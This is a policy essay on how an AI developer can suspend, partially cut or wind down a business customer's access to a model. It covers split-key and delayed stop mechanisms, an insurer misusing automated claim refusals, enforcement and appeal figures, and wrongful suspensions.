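An attacker could gain control of any mechanism for stopping a service remotely. A criminal could then demand a ransom from the insurer, and an enemy could shut down a military model just before an attack. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* makes this argument against off-switches in chips, which also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It calls such switches single points of failure and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It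 also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

Nvidia would lose chip customers who feared being switched off, but its security argument is sound. Even milder proposals draw the same objection. The Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where advanced chips are, and was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defense bill in mid-November 2026 (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Its supporters stress that the text does not require a kill switch (Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the bill would have officials study whether to add one, and that the tracking mechanisms could create new weaknesses.

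The objection is weaker for hosted services, because anyone who controls the developer's servers can already turn the model off. Refusing to build a partial stop would leave that danger in place and make a full shutdown the only option. In a deployment the customer controls, a remote stop would add a new danger, so the customer can reasonably demand more protection in return for accepting it.

Splitting control among several parties is one form of protection. Petrie suggests a license might need signatures from two-thirds of a group of regulators, and *Resourced Authority* would divide the signing key among parties such as users' representatives, a regulator and an escrow agent. In the insurer's case, the developer, the independent reviewer and an escrow agent could each hold a key, and any two could order a stop. If an attacker had a 5 percent chance of stealing any one key in a year, the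 chance of stealing at least two would be about 0.7 percent. That assumes the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all three parties used the same security software.

If the system gives notice before carrying out a stop order, the customer has time to detect a false one. The system could show every stop order to the insurer immediately but wait five working days before acting on it, unless the reviewer confirmed an emergency. An attacker would then have to keep control for a week while others were looking for them. The delay also gives a dishonest customer five more working days of misuse, so it is better suited to cases such as an insurer refusing claims unread than to weapons research.

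The most useful protection is to limit what each order can stop. If the credentials for stopping refusals can't also stop payments, an attacker who steals them can only force the insurer's handlers to do more work. The developer should keep the power to block the whole account under separate credentials, and more people should have to approve their use.

Engineers also have to decide whether the service should keep running if the system that controls access breaks down. It will stop if it uses keys that expire unless renewed, and keep running if it uses keys that last until revoked. A service that pays claims should keep running, with a grace period long enough to repair the renewal system, but access to a model that could help someone build a weapon should stop.

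## Carrying out a withdrawal

Suppose a former claims handler tells the developer that the insurer sends out refusals nobody has read. The contract allows the developer to suspend individual processes, and the developer's engineers can do so within minutes. The developer still has to decide whether the report is true, how much to switch off and when to switch it back on. Policyholders could suffer if it suspends the wrong process or does nothing.

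### Advice on pulling back a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was the first full treatment of how to pull back a model already in use. It adapts a four-stage procedure from cybersecurity, in which the developer prepares, monitors, acts, and then recovers and learns from the incident. It also describes five kinds of restriction that a developer can combine: blocking particular users, limiting how much people use the model, removing some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down.

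O'Brien and colleagues expected customer dependence to make withdrawing a model harder. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products could have come to rely on either. The researchers warned that as customers use models for more sensitive work, developers will face more pressure from customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to keep a model running.

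They advised the developer to prepare customers for losing access if their failure would endanger people. The developer and each such customer should agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and the contract should require one. The developer can keep a list of essential customers who stay connected when everyone else loses access, and should contact them first in an emergency. It should also settle refunds beforehand and exempt emergencies from its uptime promises, so that it has less financial reason to bring back a dangerous model.

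These recommendations were meant for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps strangers design a pathogen. In that situation, a list of essential customers keeps hospitals running. But if the insurer itself misuses the model, the same list could shield it from the consequences. A developer responding to a customer's misuse should therefore list essential processes instead of essential companies.

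Later guidance has mostly dealt with dangerous models too. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the same kinds of restriction and adds that developers need continuous logging and thresholds for acting. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers who sign it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if its risks become unacceptable. Anthropic's mid-2025 safety policy provided for replacing such a model with a weaker one. These measures help little when one customer misuses a model that is safe for everyone else.

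OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) is closer to the insurer's case. It lists legal requirements, the severity of a violation and any earlier violations among the factors OpenAI considers when choosing a penalty. The list doesn't include harm to people who rely on the customer, although it is not exhaustive.

### Checking the accusation

A former employee who reports misuse may be telling the truth, settling a score, or both. Before looking at any evidence, the developer's enforcement team should write down what would prove the report false. In this case, it would be the records of handlers' approvals, which the contract allows the independent reviewer to sample.

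The team must also make sure that the customer is responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A developer that looked only at the key would have blamed the company. The team can avoid this mistake, without committing the developer to any action, by asking the insurer whether it recognizes the requests.

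Suppose the sample confirms the report and shows that the practice has spread. Three of the insurer's forty processes now decide against policyholders without anyone reading the decisions. One refuses claims, one reduces payments and one rejects appeals. Together they make 500 such decisions a day. When handlers review some of them, they reverse one in ten, so about 50 people a day are wrongly losing money.

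The team then uses the cost worksheet to estimate collateral harm. The insurer has installed backups for the processes that pay claims, but six other processes, all unrelated to the misuse, still have none. Those six handle 400 requests a day, including approvals for hospital treatment and emergency repairs.

### A full stop, a partial cut or a wind-down

Suppose the insurer needs ten days to get handlers reading every decision again. The developer could suspend all forty processes until then, suspend only the three, or end the contract and give the insurer 60 days to move all forty elsewhere.

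| | Full stop | Cut to the three processes | 60-day wind-down of all forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the misuse stops | At once | At once | After 60 days, unless it continues with the next supplier |
| People who wrongly lose money after the developer acts | None | None | 3,000 |
| People kept waiting | 4,000 | None, if the handlers keep up | None, if the move takes less than 60 days |
| Time to restore service | 10 days | 10 days for the three; the others keep running | Depends on how fast the insurer can move |
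| Cost to the insurer | About $40m | About $0.9m | About $23m for the move |

Cutting off all of the insurer's access prevents no more misuse than the partial cutoff, and it keeps 4,000 people waiting, some of them for medical treatment. A full cutoff would make sense only if the developer could not tell which processes were involved in the misuse, or if the insurer began sending the prohibited work through its other keys.

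The partial cut is clearly the best first step, but it leaves the insurer no spare capacity. Its staff can handle 500 cases a day by hand and would have to take over exactly that many, so a few absences would start a backlog. The cut may also be too mild to prevent repeated misuse unless the developer threatens a wider one.

Over the 60 days of the wind-down, 3,000 policyholders would wrongly lose money. The wind-down could also end before the insurer is ready. If the insurer needed seven months to move, as the Pentagon did, the six processes without a fallback could be down for about five months, during which policyholders would make 60,000 requests. The insurer should therefore move those six first. A wind-down is reasonable if the developer no longer trusts the insurer, provided the developer switches off the three offending processes on the first day.

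### Warning the customer and restoring service

Giving the insurer five working days' notice to make its case before it loses access would mean that about 250 more people wrongly lose money. The developer can reduce this substantial harm by asking the insurer to have handlers read as many decisions as they can during the notice period. The insurer can reopen the remaining cases later. If the developer suspects a weapons program, it should suspend access first and hear the customer afterwards.

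The notice should name the rule, the three processes, the evidence and the date of the suspension, and explain how the insurer can prevent it. The developer should also phone the insurer, since some of DigiCert's customers mistook its warning email for a scam. It should call someone with authority over the three processes, because the engineer who manages the keys may not know how the claims department works.

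O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. A customer that has fixed an ordinary breach should get its service back much more easily, or other customers will have little reason to cooperate. The developer can restore the three processes as soon as the reviewer confirms that handlers are reading the decisions, then ask for another sample a month later.

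None of this helps the people who have already lost money. If all three processes had run this way for 250 working days, about 12,500 people would have wrongly lost money. The developer probably can't force the insurer to reopen those cases, but an insurance regulator might. The developer should also find out why it didn't discover the problem until a former employee sent a letter.

### Who should decide

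The account manager can explain how the insurer's processes fit together, but should not decide whether to suspend its access, because the manager's pay depends on keeping the customer. A manager who earns a 2 percent commission on the insurer's $10m annual bill would lose $200,000 a year if the account closed. If the manager made the decision, the insurer would also soon learn to ask the manager to withdraw warnings.

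O'Brien and colleagues recommend giving one team clear responsibility, and suggest a security operations center, which monitors a company's systems around the clock. The company should write down in advance who may decide what. In one of their scenarios, the team's leader shuts down a dangerous model while the chief executive is asleep, as the company's instructions allow. They also cite Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker could pull to stop the production line.

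A similar rule would suit narrow cuts that the developer can quickly reverse. The duty team could suspend the three processes on its own, but a full cutoff should require approval from a senior executive outside sales who has read the estimate of collateral harm. Enforcement staff are biased too, because their job is to catch misuse and they never meet the people waiting for hospital treatment.

Anthropic's Safeguards team both enforces the usage policy and investigates appeals, according to the company's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Anthropic may well assign each appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision, but a customer facing heavy losses could reasonably ask for a reviewer from outside the team.

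### What the enforcement figures show

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table compares these figures with Anthropic's totals for late 2025 and late 2024, the latter from its *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
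| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In each period there were three or four appeals for every 100 bans, but in 2026 a much larger share of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more carefully. The success rate is also weak evidence about bans that nobody appealed, because some innocent users give up and resellers who open thousands of fake accounts probably abandon most of them without appealing.

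The totals cover more than misuse, because Anthropic also bans people who create accounts in countries it does not serve. By comparison, platforms in the EU have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission. Those decisions covered individual posts as well as accounts, so Anthropic's lower reversal rate does not show that it makes fewer mistakes.

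OpenAI's EU figures are even less informative about business customers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT among its services but not the API, which a customer like the insurer would use. OpenAI also counts some warnings as suspensions, which makes suspensions look more common in the data than they were.

Neither company appears to have published a case in which it cut off a large business customer for misuse. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as notable and novel rather than typical, and they mainly involve spies, criminals, propagandists and surveillance contractors. In one, Anthropic banned an account it linked to S2T, a commercial surveillance company. But S2T's project was still a pilot, so S2T probably did not depend much on Claude.

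Anthropic estimates that it earned $1.7bn to $2.3bn from rule-breaking customers in nine months. Divided among the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first six months, that is only $150 to $200 each, but a few large customers could still have provided much of the money.

Completely cutting off a large customer would be hard to hide, so the lack of published cases is some evidence that developers rarely do it. If each such suspension had an even chance of becoming public, the chance that ten would all stay secret would be about one in 1,000. But outsiders would probably never notice if a developer suspended three processes out of forty. As with the cloud companies, they also can't tell from the lack of cases whether customers complied after a private warning or broke the rules without consequence.

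Anthropic could settle much of this without naming anyone. For customers who pay at least $100,000 a year, it could publish how many it found in breach, how many fixed the problem after a warning, and how many lost some or all of their access.

### When the developer is wrong

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Anthropic did not specify in its email which rule Belo had broken, and Belo could appeal only through an online form, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Employees lost their conversation histories and the software integrations they used every day. Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly, and the company regained access after 15 hours. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*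 (2026) attributes the suspension to a mistake by Anthropic's automated safeguards.

Customers with less publicity may wait longer. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous account, describes a ban on an agricultural technology company with about 70 users. The company's administrators couldn't see its bills because the ban covered their email addresses too. They wondered whether conversations about fertilizer or satellites had caused the ban, and had received no reply from Anthropic. Nobody has verified the account, but the complaint is reasonable. A company that doesn't know what it did wrong can't correct it, and may avoid harmless work out of fear.

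A mistake that affects many users at once is easier to spot. OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts on June 5, 2026, and restored them in under three hours, according to Pulsetic's copy of its status log, *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). Mistakes about a particular group can last longer because each person sees only one case. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that users complained in October 2026 that Anthropic had banned them after they proved their identity with Russian documents. If Anthropic took a Russian passport as proof that someone was in Russia, it would also have banned Russians living in countries it serves.

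An outside reviewer can correct such mistakes only if the developer provides the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and online platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts. A developer should therefore preserve the requests that led to a suspension and let the customer download its own records during the suspension.

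The insurer should at least learn which rule it is accused of breaking, see the evidence and be able to put its case to someone who did not make the accusation. OpenAI promises less, saying only that it "may" notify users of its reasons. Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, since a criminal could use them to avoid detection, but telling the insurer that 140 approvals are missing would not help anyone evade a filter.

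Missed misuse deserves the same attention, and is harder to find because the victims rarely complain to the developer. A policyholder whose claim the model refused may not know that a model was involved. Anthropic admits that in one case Claude helped people linked to Chinese security agencies across many sessions without its safeguards intervening. A developer can estimate how much misuse it misses by checking a random sample of the customer processes that raised no alarm. If it checked 300 of 10,000 such processes and found three breaches, it would probably be missing about 100 in all.

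### Other ways a withdrawal fails

A withdrawal can cut off more than it needs to. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to comply with an order that covered only foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, Fortune reported. A developer that suspends three of an insurer's forty processes should watch the traffic from the other thirty-seven. If that traffic also drops, the developer has probably switched off something those processes need, and it should not wait for the insurer to work out which key is missing.

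A banned customer may move to a rival or no longer need the developer's model. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that let virologists use Claude in countries Anthropic does not serve. The operator was back within days, and the platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system did not need Claude to run, so the ban did not stop it.

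Developers can warn each other about customers like these. A tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find an account that was producing fake grassroots political posts in Kenya. But a mistaken warning could leave an innocent company without any supplier, so a developer should normally hear a business customer's side before warning competing developers. If the insurer leaves, the developer can tell the insurance regulator what it found, where the law and the contract allow, and the regulator can act whichever model the insurer uses.

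Threatening a suspension and then dropping the threat is a failure that the developer can find in its own records, as a warning whose deadline passed with neither a fix nor a suspension. The easiest way to prevent it is to have the suspension approved before anyone sends the warning. If the insurer then proves that handlers did read the decisions, the developer should withdraw the accusation in writing. Otherwise the insurer may conclude that the developer was afraid to suspend it.

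**Endless extensions.** A customer that keeps asking for more time may be moving as fast as it can, or hoping that the developer will give up. The developer can tell by counting the processes that have moved. If only five of thirty-seven have moved after 30 days of a 60-day wind-down, the full move will take more than seven months at that rate. The developer should raise this on day 30, while there is still time to add engineers or reorder the work. It can then extend service only for the processes that people urgently need and switch off the others on schedule. The developer should also ask whether the customer can afford the move, since a lack of money held up the rural carriers that used Huawei's equipment.
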